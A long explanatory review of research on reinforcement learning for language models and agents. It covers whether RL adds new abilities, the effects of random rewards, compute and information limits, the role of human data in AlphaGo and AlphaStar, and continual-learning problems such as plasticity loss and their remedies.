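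On physics problems, ProRL v2's entire gain came from finishing more answers within the 8,000-token limit used in its training. Where the starting models already finished nearly all their answers, most of the gain came from more reliably solving problems they could already solve. Solving problems they couldn't solve before added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and just 3.5% held up when the models tried again or when someone read the solutions.

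Counting a problem as new if the starting model failed it eight times is a lenient test, because that model might have solved it on the ninth attempt. The small reach is therefore strong evidence that these 20 models gained few new abilities in physics and mathematics. But reach is gains minus losses, so it doesn't show how many problems a model gained and how many it lost.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, counted the gains and losses separately. They trained a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 on about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number became unsolvable, so total pass@256 fell. (The base model might have solved some of the new ones with more tries. A problem that it solves once in a thousand attempts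 has a 77% chance of staying unsolved after 256.)

They think the cause is practice on problems that the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the estimated pass@256 is almost exactly 100%. More practice can't raise it, but does make the model's common solutions more frequent at the expense of rarer ones. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

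When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on hard tests rose above the base model's. There were no correct answers to reinforce, so the researchers gave wrong ones a reward of −1, which made the model less likely to repeat them and more likely to try something else. So the loss of rare solutions comes at least partly from how developers choose practice problems, which they can change.

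### What has to be there first

That method steers a model away from its mistakes, but standard RL needs at least an occasional success. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a task that the base model never solved. Four RL methods, including two that try to credit useful intermediate steps, earned no reward on it and did not improve the model. All four succeeded in a setting where the base model started with a success rate of about 20%.

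A better reward can sometimes lead a model to its first success. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports experiments with programming tasks on which a model's pass@k was zero. The researchers first rewarded the model for the share of tests that each program passed, until it very occasionally wrote one that passed them all. They then rewarded only complete success. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before it suddenly found the key strategy, and it ended up solving almost every problem of that type. This is some of the best evidence that RL can teach a model something new, because nobody showed it a solution, although people did have to supply tests that made partial credit possible.

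Another remedy is to show the model part of the answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the limit of a model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher and then uses RL to consolidate what the model learned. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The new reasoning came from the teacher, so the gain is less clearly due to experience.

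RL can teach a model to combine skills. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model learned separate functions, f and g, but was given no examples of them combined as f(g(x)). For example, g might remove the first letter of a word and f might reverse the result, so that "stone" becomes "tone" and then "enot". RL taught the model to combine functions, and the skill carried over to new cases. In Qu's own tests on three small models, some knew every function but never produced a complete solution in training, so they didn't improve. They improved only after a modest number of worked examples of combinations gave RL something to reinforce.

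Nobody knows exactly which skills an ordinary language model's pretraining text contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic problems, each of which took 2 to 10 operations to solve. On new problems of that length, RL improved pass@1 but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, as long as the model practised on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which it could sometimes solve. Practising on problems of 17 to 20 operations was too hard to help.

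Zhang and colleagues also varied the settings of the problems, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When problems with a particular setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, RL failed to teach the model to solve them, even though they made up half of its RL practice. With 1%, the model learned to solve even the longest ones. So the text doesn't have to contain the full skill, but it must contain some of it for RL to build on. Yue and colleagues mostly tested contest mathematics and programming, which pretraining text covers well, and that may be why they found so few new abilities.

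### Random rewards

RL can improve a model's score without teaching it new skills or giving it useful practice. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so whatever improved the score must already have been in the model.

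The same treatment did little for Llama and OLMo models and made some worse. The gains also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research. *Checking the Checkers* gives three competing explanations.

Shao and colleagues' explanation is that GRPO strengthens habits the model already has. The algorithm clips each update, so it stops pushing a token's probability up or down once that probability has changed by a set proportion, say 20%. A token at 5% can rise to 6% or fall to 4%. A token at 90% has an upper limit of 108%, which it can never reach, so clipping restrains only its fall. Random pushes up and down therefore don't cancel out, and common tokens become more common. Qwen's habit was to reason by writing computer code, which works well on these problems. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works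 with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers that used code rose from about 65% to more than 90%.

Other researchers suspect the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. On a new test that Qwen couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady gains. The third explanation is that strong models improve for reasons unrelated to clipping, which some researchers think has too small an effect to matter.

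*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports an experiment on two versions of the same OLMo model, taken from different points in its training on text. Both were trained on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards, but the results differed. Luck in which answers earned a reward can't easily explain the difference, and neither can clipping in the training algorithm alone, so some of the effect must depend on what each version had already learned.

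These findings complicate the pass@k dispute, because much of the evidence comes from Qwen2.5 models. A base model that has memorised part of a test will do very well on it when given 256 attempts, which makes RL seem to add less than it does. The rise in pass@1 after RL may also come partly from better recall.

### How much computation goes into RL

Early in 2025, RL was still a small part of training. By DeepSeek's figures, R1-Zero's RL took about 101,000 GPU hours, roughly 4% of the 2.66 million used to pretrain the base model. In June, SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, wrote that laboratories generally spent little on RL compared with pretraining.

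The balance of computation has since shifted toward RL, though the leading laboratories don't publish the split between RL and pretraining. In a later article, SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from RL and other training after pretraining. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) cites Cursor's statement that the RL for its Composer 1.5 agent used more computation than the pretraining of its base model. However, Composer specializes in work that a computer can often check, so it may not be typical.

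A laboratory's final training runs also use only part of its computation. Epoch AI found that these runs were a small share of research and development spending at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Comparisons of pretraining with RL leave out most of the rest.

More RL brings diminishing returns. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate:

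success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the rate before RL, A is the ceiling, C is the computation used so far, M is the amount that brings the model halfway to the ceiling, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, M is 10,000 chip-hours and B is 1. It reaches 40% after 10,000 chip-hours, 52% after 40,000 and 56% after 90,000. A method that does better with little computation may have a lower ceiling, so a short trial can lead researchers to choose the method that would do worse in a long run.

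The base model affects how much RL can achieve. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained language models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them by RL on puzzles. Models that predicted human moves better before RL scored higher after it, and those with more pretraining data improved faster. A model with 1 billion weights trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

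On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced more wrong moves.

Shen and colleagues then calculated how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between pretraining and RL. When the total was small, nearly all of it should go into pretraining. For a model with 20 million weights, the RL share that gave the best success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew. More pretraining was often better, though, for solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts.

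The mildest version of Silver and Sutton's prediction, that most training effort will move to experience, fits the current trend. If Cursor's statement is accurate, the prediction has already come true for at least one product. The chess results suggest that shifting effort toward RL makes sense as budgets grow, but the best share for RL in those experiments was never more than about a third of the budget. They also suggest that better pretraining makes RL more worthwhile, so a laboratory that invests heavily in experience still has good reason to improve its base models.

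Computation is also a poor measure of how much a model learns from each source. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that on long tasks RL yields about a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same computation. So even if RL used most of a model's training computation, the model could still have learned most of what it knows from text.

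## Is human text a good starting point for learning from experience, or does it hold the learner back?

An agent that doesn't learn from text has to get the knowledge a language model takes from text somewhere else. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, a post he wrote after listening to Sutton's interview with Patel, Karpathy (2025) points out that animals inherit much of their knowledge through evolution. Developers aren't going to rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a model on a vast supply of documents, and he calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution". He sees it as one answer to the cold-start problem, which is that a network with billions of random weights needs a great deal of information before its attempts are good enough to learn from. Predicting text supplies that information, and reinforcement learning can follow.

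Karpathy accepts much of Sutton's criticism. He agrees that people shape language models at every stage by writing the text, selecting the fine-tuning examples and choosing the RL tasks. He writes that an algorithm that learned from experience alone would be a huge breakthrough, but he doubts the two examples that people usually offer as proof that one could exist. He argues that animals don't start from scratch, and that Go is so simple and closed that it is essentially "a harder version of tic tac toe".

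In his interview with Karpathy, Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy agreed that DNA encodes learning algorithms but said developers want useful systems, not animals.

Patel (2025) defends pretraining in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, using a comparison between pretraining data and fossil fuels made by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Both will run out, but Patel argues that this didn't make fossil fuels a dead end, because nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. The comparison also fits Sutton's view, since economies built on fossil fuels have found them hard to give up.

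Patel also argues that imitation is a kind of reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, in which the model guesses a token and is rewarded according to how good the guess was. He concedes that this teaches the model what a person would say, but thinks the important question is whether it helps the model learn from real results later. He expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first and then build systems that follow Sutton's design.

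### How often would chance succeed?

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each with ten options, and only one sequence earns a reward. An agent that chooses at random will succeed, on average, once in 10²⁰ tries. At a million tries a second, it would take about three million years to earn its first reward.

Suppose training on text gives the agent a prior that puts a probability of 0.7 on the right option at every step. The agent then gets all 20 steps right with probability 0.7²⁰, or about once in 1,250 tries, and any laboratory can run that many.

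By the same arithmetic, a prior could also hold an agent back. Suppose that at one of the 20 steps people nearly always do the wrong thing, so the prior gives the right option a probability of only 0.001. The agent then succeeds about once in 880,000 tries. If it ignored the prior at that step and chose at random, it would succeed about once in 8,800. Silver and Sutton worry about this kind of step when they say that imitation can't lead to new discoveries. But the prior would have to be this wrong at six of the 20 steps before an agent did better by ignoring it altogether.

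The calculation assumes that the agent gets no reward along the way. If every right step earned a point, even an agent with no prior would have at most 200 options to test, ten at each step. This is why Dreamer could find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples when it was rewarded for reaching a list of milestones. Few real tasks come with such a list, and people usually have to write one.

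### One bit per episode

Once an agent has begun to succeed, it faces another limit. A reward that says only "pass" or "fail" carries at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a coin toss, however long the attempt was. It carries the whole bit only if the agent passes half the time. In a post on his Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel compares this with pretraining for an answer that is one token long. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, the most it can learn is

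from being told the answer: −log₂ p bits

from being told only whether it was right: −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

| Chance of a right answer | Told the answer | Told pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.0002 bits |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

The top row describes an untrained network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. In Patel's example, it has to complete "The sky is". Pretraining gives it the correct next word, "blue". With RL, it might guess "halcyon", learn that this is wrong, and still have nearly 100,000 tokens left to try. So imitation isn't quite the same as RL with short episodes, because it provides the right answer even when the guess is wrong. RL has the advantage only in the bottom row, where the model is already good.

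RL compares even less favorably with pretraining when models write long outputs. Toby Ord, in an analysis for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a model can learn about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining. In RL, the reasoning models of 2025 wrote at least 10,000 tokens to gain at most one bit, and agents on long tasks may write more than a million. Ord adds that these are upper limits and that some bits are more useful than others. For example, the exact wording of a hasty forum comment has very little value, but knowing whether a task succeeded is nearly always useful.

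*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops that last point. RL can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten training steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing. The paper proposes that this is because the few bits of information RL provides are all about success at the task, while most of the bits from pretraining are about something else. RL can therefore make small, precisely targeted changes to a strong model, but it could not teach a model English. The argument is openly speculative, though it fits the experiments in which RL failed whenever the base model never succeeded.

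Ord's own explanation is that RL teaches narrow skills in depth, while text teaches a little about everything. He predicts that as developers rely more on RL, new models will have fewer abilities that nobody trained them for. He also thinks RL will become expensive to scale. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that 10,000 times as much RL training improves performance about as much as letting a model use 100 times as much computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data on RL scaling are limited and that RL has probably become much more efficient since the models behind those results.

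### Learning more from each attempt

Karpathy criticised RL in his interview with Patel too. Suppose a model uses 3,000 tokens on a false start and then solves the problem in another 2,000. The usual training method reinforces all 5,000, including the false start. Karpathy said a person would never learn that way, because they would review the work and decide which parts were good.

Sutton's agent would also learn from what it observes. It could use its value function to detect that its position got worse during the false start. Its world model would receive the right answer at every step, as a network does in pretraining, so the agent could learn many bits from an attempt that earns no reward. The shortage of information is therefore an objection to learning from reward alone. The cold-start problem remains, because an agent that acts at random will mostly observe the results of acting at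 random.

There is good evidence that value functions help. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), describe AlphaStar, a DeepMind agent for a strategy game in which players build armies and can't see most of what the opponent is doing. They trained versions of the agent with different learning rules against a fixed set of opponents. The version with a basic rule won 49% of games on average. Adding temporal-difference learning raised this to 73%, and a further rule that favours better-than-average stretches of play raised it to 82%. During training, they gave the value function information about the opponent's side of the game that the agent itself didn't have. Without this information, the win rate fell from 82% to 22%.

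These methods have been less useful for language models. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that developers have tried value functions and stores of past experience, but that simpler methods like GRPO work better. Patel says the obvious equivalent of a world model is to train a language model to predict every token it observes while it works, but researchers have told him that the simplest version doesn't work very well. He suggests letting the model decide when to fine-tune itself and on what. Karpathy isn't convinced by Sutton's view that temporal-difference learning explains how people pursue a goal for ten years, and suspects they do it by some means other than reinforcement learning.

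### Go, with and without human games

The best test of a human starting point is to train the same system with and without one, and the closest example is in Go. DeepMind's early versions of AlphaGo first learned to imitate 100,000 games by strong amateurs, then improved by self-play, according to Quanta Magazine (2017). AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0.

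That famous score is weak evidence about human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues tested the network improvements separately, using the same training games each time, two of them each added about 600 Elo points. (Elo is a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.) For a fairer comparison, they trained a network of the new design to imitate human players. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours, even though the imitating network was always better at predicting human moves.

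That network never learned from experience, however, so it represents imitation alone. Patel and Karpathy defend imitation followed by experience, and AlphaGo Master is a better example of that. It used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but also used human games and input features designed by people. It beat the world's top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master by 89 games to 11 and had a rating of 5,185 to Master's 4,858.

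The program without human knowledge was clearly better, but Master, which had it, was already far better than any person. The result doesn't show whether the human games did any harm, because Master also had the hand-designed features. Patel thinks human data stops helping much at a large enough scale, but doesn't necessarily do harm.

### StarCraft, with and without human games

AlphaStar began by imitating recordings of human games. With no further training, it was better than 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of playing against a large and varied group of other agents, it was better than 99.8%. It still couldn't beat the very best players, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*.

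People also influenced AlphaStar throughout its RL training. It paid a penalty whenever its choices differed from those of the imitation-trained agent, and it sometimes earned a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues removed these aids one by one in a smaller experiment, with one map and one of the game's three races, and rated the results on an Elo scale where a player that does nothing scores 0:

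| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

The agent without human data did worse than the game's "very easy" computer opponent, which scored 418. Starting from imitation helped a great deal, but RL then added only 84 points when nothing kept the agent close to human play, compared with 604 when the penalty and the human strategies did. In StarCraft, then, the agent needed human play both as a starting point and as a guide while it learned from experience.

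The smaller experiment was also short, so an agent without human data might have improved with more practice. Human examples have an extra advantage in a game against people, since they show the agent what its opponents are likely to do.

### Why the two games differ

A Go player chooses from at most 361 points, or passes. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game took thousands of actions. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so RL trains it to stop building them. To make aircraft worth having, it would have to stumble on a long and precise sequence of actions that human games already contain.

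AlphaGo Zero also got far more than one bit from each game. It had the rules of Go, so it could simulate 1,600 continuations before each move, and its network learned to prefer the moves this search favoured as well as to predict the winner. AlphaStar had no such search to learn from. The results of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games contain at most 4.9 million bits, but training used about 1.4 billion positions from those games, counting repeats, each with the search's probabilities for every move.

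Self-play also suited Go. A result carries the most information when an agent wins about half the time, and playing itself gave AlphaGo Zero an equal opponent from its first random game. In StarCraft, however, strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A, so an agent that only plays itself can cycle through strategies without improving overall.

Most of the work people want agents to do looks more like StarCraft than Go, because it involves many possible actions and hidden information. StarCraft is easier to learn from than most of that work, since it has a clear winner and can be simulated exactly and endlessly. Learning from scratch still failed there, at least in the short experiment, which supports Karpathy's doubts about Go as a model for everything else. But the failure doesn't show that the starting point has to be text, because AlphaStar started by imitating players' actions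 rather than learning from written strategy.

### What would show lock-in?

Sutton thinks that starting from human knowledge locks researchers into that approach. Javed accepts pretraining, but he told Sequoia that developers can't simply add Oak Lab's algorithms to an existing model. If he is right, the problem is the existing model's weights, not the text it was trained on. A developer could train a new model on the same text with the new algorithms and would lose only the cost of the old model.

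Researchers could in principle test Javed's claim by training two models on the same text, one using Oak Lab's methods from the start and the other switching to them afterwards. Both models would then keep learning while in use. If the second learned as well as the first, existing models could also switch to these methods without being held back by their earlier training.

It is harder to find out whether text itself limits a network. The test would compare two networks with the same design, RL algorithm and amount of computation, with only one of them trained on text. If there were lock-in, the network trained on text would perform better at first but worse in the end. AlphaGo Zero and Master come close to showing this pattern. AlphaGeometry2's two models ended up performing equally well, and in Minecraft, the agent that OpenAI trained without human video made almost no progress. Nobody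 can run the comparison yet for an agent that does many kinds of work, because the network without text would earn no rewards. The loss of rare solutions during RL may be a sign that a model is stuck near its prior, but developers can reduce that loss by choosing harder practice problems.

Starting from text may also make it harder to use some of the methods that get the most out of experience. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* suggests that pretraining adjusts a network's weights so finely that almost any imprecise update does damage. Agents that learned Atari games from scratch could reuse old experience freely, but in a language model, tiny numerical differences between the software that writes the attempts and the software that trains on them can make learning collapse. Researchers could test the paper's explanation by adding the same value function to a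 text-trained network and an untrained one, in a game that both can learn.

Sutton's original claim is about researchers, and some of their behaviour fits it. When RL fails on a harder task, laboratories often respond with "mid-training", an extra round of imitation on examples that resemble the task. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data in recent years, and thinks that developers have mostly given them broader and better data. But this is lock-in only if the laboratories are also neglecting a better method, and no system that learns without human data yet matches language models across a wide range of tasks.

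The history that Sutton cites should also include researchers who began with human knowledge and then dropped it, as Silver's team did with AlphaGo Zero, published 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Two years later, Silver was one of the two lead contacts for the AlphaStar paper. That work used human games again because they were needed for StarCraft.

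## Can a deep network go on learning without end?

A network that keeps training, whether it starts from text or from random weights, runs into two problems. It may lose old skills as it learns new ones (catastrophic forgetting), and it may slowly get worse at learning anything new (loss of plasticity). Companies avoid both by freezing a language model's weights before release. Sutton's agent would never stop training, so it needs a solution to both. Constantin reports that Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" when he announced Oak Lab.

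### Measuring the two failures

Researchers measure forgetting by training a network on one task, then on others, and then testing it on the first. In *SAPD* (2026), a language-model agent completed 51.6% of its tasks in a mock online shop after supervised fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning on household tasks cut that to 22.7%, and fine-tuning on questions that require a search engine cut it to 2.3%.

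To measure plasticity, researchers train a network on a long series of new tasks, all about equally hard, and check whether it learns the late ones as well as the early ones. The test doesn't measure memory of the old tasks, so a network can have perfect plasticity even if it forgets all of them. It can also lose the ability to learn new tasks while still remembering every old one.

### Thousands of tasks in a row

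The best-known evidence on plasticity comes from Sutton's group in Alberta. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes. Its 1,000 classes gave them half a million possible pairs, and each pair was a task, such as telling cats from houses. They trained a network on 1,200 pictures from one pair, going through them 250 times, tested it on 200 others, and then trained it on the next pair.

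The networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which can learn only very simple patterns. Changing the step size affected when the decline began but didn't prevent it.

In another test, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five classes of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still training on the earlier ones. Dohare and colleagues compared it at each stage with a new network trained from scratch on the same classes. The earlier training helped up to about 40 classes, but by 100 the old network was 5% less accurate than the new one. This late onset may explain why plasticity loss went unnoticed for so long, since developers usually fine-tune a network only a few times.

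The group also trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to walk with PPO, a standard RL algorithm. They changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The ant walked well until the first change, then did worse after each one. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps, the point where researchers usually stop this experiment, and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing every episode. Dohare and colleagues blame both problems, because the ant forgot a good way of walking and then couldn't learn it again.

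To look for causes, they used a cheaper test with pictures of handwritten digits, whose pixels they scrambled in a new way for each of 800 tasks. Three things changed inside the networks as plasticity fell:

- Units died. The units in these networks output zero when their total input is negative. If a unit outputs zero for every example, gradient descent can't change its incoming weights, so it stays useless. Up to a quarter of the units died.
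- Weights grew. Large weights tend to slow gradient descent.
- Units became alike. If 100 units produce only ten distinct patterns between them, the network starts its next task with little more than ten useful units.

A new network has small, random weights and a wide variety of active units, and it gradually loses these advantages during training. But the three changes explain only part of the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training, reduced plasticity without noticeably affecting any of the three.

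### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the calculation that tells gradient descent how much each weight contributed to an error. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, leaves that calculation alone and adds a few steps after each update:

1. It scores how useful each unit is. A unit's contribution is the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights. If the output is 0.5 and the outgoing weights are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, the contribution is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The score is a running average of these contributions, so a dead unit's score sinks towards zero.
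2. It protects new units. A unit is safe from replacement until it has been through a set number of updates, which was 100 in the ImageNet test.
3. It works out whether a replacement is due. With a rate of one unit in 100,000 per update, a layer of 512 units replaces one about every 200 updates.
4. It replaces the unprotected unit with the lowest score. The new unit gets random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. That also gives it a score of zero, which is why it needs protection until gradient descent has found a use for it.

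Sutton calls this "generate and test" because the algorithm generates random units and backpropagation tests whether they are useful. Networks that used it kept their plasticity through 5,000 ImageNet tasks, and the 18-layer network no longer fell behind one trained from scratch. The ant kept improving too, although it also needed slight L2 regularisation, which pulls every weight towards zero.

### Simpler remedies

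Dohare and colleagues compared their algorithm with several existing methods:

| Method | What it does | Effect on plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | Pulls all weights towards zero | Often helped, but the ant needed a pull so strong that it stopped finding better ways to walk |
| Shrink and Perturb | Does the same and adds random noise | Almost solved the digit test, but only with the right amount of noise |
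| Online normalisation | Rescales the output of each layer | Helped at first, then made the decline steeper |
| Adam | Scales updates by the size of recent gradients | Made it much worse, with about 60% of units dead |
| ReDo | Resets units chosen by a different score | Helped the ant, but less than L2 regularisation alone |
| Full reset | Starts again from random weights | Restores it, but loses everything learned |

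Adam's failure matters most for reinforcement learning, where it is the default method for updating weights.

On ImageNet, a network trained with continual backpropagation gained mainly speed from its earlier tasks. It ended up only slightly more accurate than a network reset before each task, but on the 5,000th task it reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the images, while the reset network needed about 125.

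None of this prevents forgetting. The score measures only what a unit does with current data, so the algorithm may replace a unit that was essential to last month's task but is idle today. Dohare and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't address forgetting, and suggest a score that takes older data into account.

### Step sizes that the network learns

Sutton proposes to address forgetting by giving every weight its own step size. He told Sequoia Capital that most of these would be tiny, so a new example would make changes "just to the right places". His 1992 algorithm IDBD learns these step sizes during training. *Learning to Accelerate by the Methods of Step-size Planning* (2022) traces the idea to a method that Jacobs published in 1988 with Sutton's help.

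Adam also gives each weight its own step size, but it uses a fixed rule, dividing each update by the typical size of recent gradients. IDBD instead adjusts its step sizes to reduce the prediction error. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) illustrates the difference with a problem in which the correct values of some weights never change while others keep flipping. IDBD learns small step sizes for the constant weights and keeps large ones for those that flip, which separates lasting knowledge from knowledge that goes out of date, as continual learning requires.

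A learned step size can grow too large. For a predictor with one input x, an update with step size α changes the prediction by α × x² × the error. If x is 2, a step size of 0.25 removes the whole error. A larger step size overshoots, and one above 0.5 makes the error bigger with every update. To avoid overshooting, IDBD has to keep α below 1/x².

IDBD was designed for linear predictors. *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2019) applies the idea to temporal-difference learning, and *Learning to Forget* combines it with adaptive weight decay. Deep networks are harder because the inputs to each layer change as the layers below it learn, so a step size that suited a unit's old inputs may not suit its new ones. Oak Lab's NetworkIDBD is meant to deal with this.

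### Learning from one sample at a time

Sutton also wants an agent to learn from each moment as it happens and then discard the raw data. Most deep RL agents instead store past experience in a replay buffer, which may hold a million steps, and train on random batches from it. Averaging over a batch reduces noise, and mixing old and new experience keeps the network from adapting to just the last few seconds. When DeepMind introduced DQN in 2015, its researchers warned that without replay, learning could "diverge catastrophically".

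Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, measured the problem on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk. They cut the buffers of DQN, PPO and a third algorithm, SAC, to a single step and picked the best of 30 settings for each task. The typical score was close to a random agent's. Older algorithms designed for streams of data did no better when used to train deep networks.

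Their repair, Stream-X, has three parts. It rescales observations and rewards using running averages, so that a game with scores in the thousands doesn't cause enormous updates. It normalises the signals inside each layer, and starts the network with few connections so that learning about one situation interferes less with others. It also limits the size of each update:

v ← max(βv, |u|)

w ← w + α × u/v

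Here u is the change that the learning rule proposes for weight w, v is a record of the largest recent proposal, α is the step size, and β is a number below 1 that makes the record fade. Suppose u is usually about 0.1 and a surprise makes it 10. Under an ordinary update, the weight would move a hundred times as far as usual. With this rule, v rises to 10 at once, so the weight moves by α, the furthest it can move in one step.

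The agents also use eligibility traces, fading records of recent gradients that allow a prediction error to correct earlier predictions as well as the latest one. This helps because an agent without a buffer can't go back to those moments later.

Stream-X often did about as well as methods with buffers, using a single group of settings for each algorithm. It also coped with a version of the ant test in which the floor switched between high friction and almost none every 2 million steps, while SAC collapsed after the first switch and never recovered. The Stream-X agent got better at both floors with practice, though Elsayed and colleagues can't say whether it remembered how to walk on each or relearned it every time. Another agent learned Pong from the screen image on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory. Its win rate against a simple scripted opponent rose from about 45% to 97%.

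Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made things worse, but they tested a different kind from the one in Stream-X. Stream-X uses layer normalisation, which other researchers have found helps to preserve plasticity.

Other groups have built on Stream-X. In *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, Sharifnassab, Elsayed, Sutton and colleagues (2026) first decide how much an update should achieve, such as removing a tenth of the error, and then calculate the step size that does it. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) extends streaming to agents that can't observe everything they need to know. In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) also trained agents to predict their own future internal states, because using each observation only once wastes much of what could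 be learned from it. A real robot learned over 11 hours to turn to face a set direction, but according to *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), four-legged walking and handling objects are still hard to learn from scratch with streaming methods.

Giving up the buffer also removes a protection against forgetting, because a streaming agent has to keep all its old skills in its weights. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learned four driving tasks one after another, including two kinds of parking. PPO and an agent with a world model forgot earlier tasks after each switch. SAC remembered them for as long as its buffer still held enough old examples.

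### Do large language models lose plasticity?

Dohare and colleagues' networks were tiny compared with a language model. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, repeated the test on transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion of Chinese, and so on through eight languages, then started again with English. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned.

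Learning other languages helped with Vietnamese at first, but every model eventually began to learn it more slowly. The larger the model, the later this happened:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

P is the number of weights, and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins. A model with ten times as many weights lasts only about 6.7 times as long. The formula predicts that the decline begins after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights, and after 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

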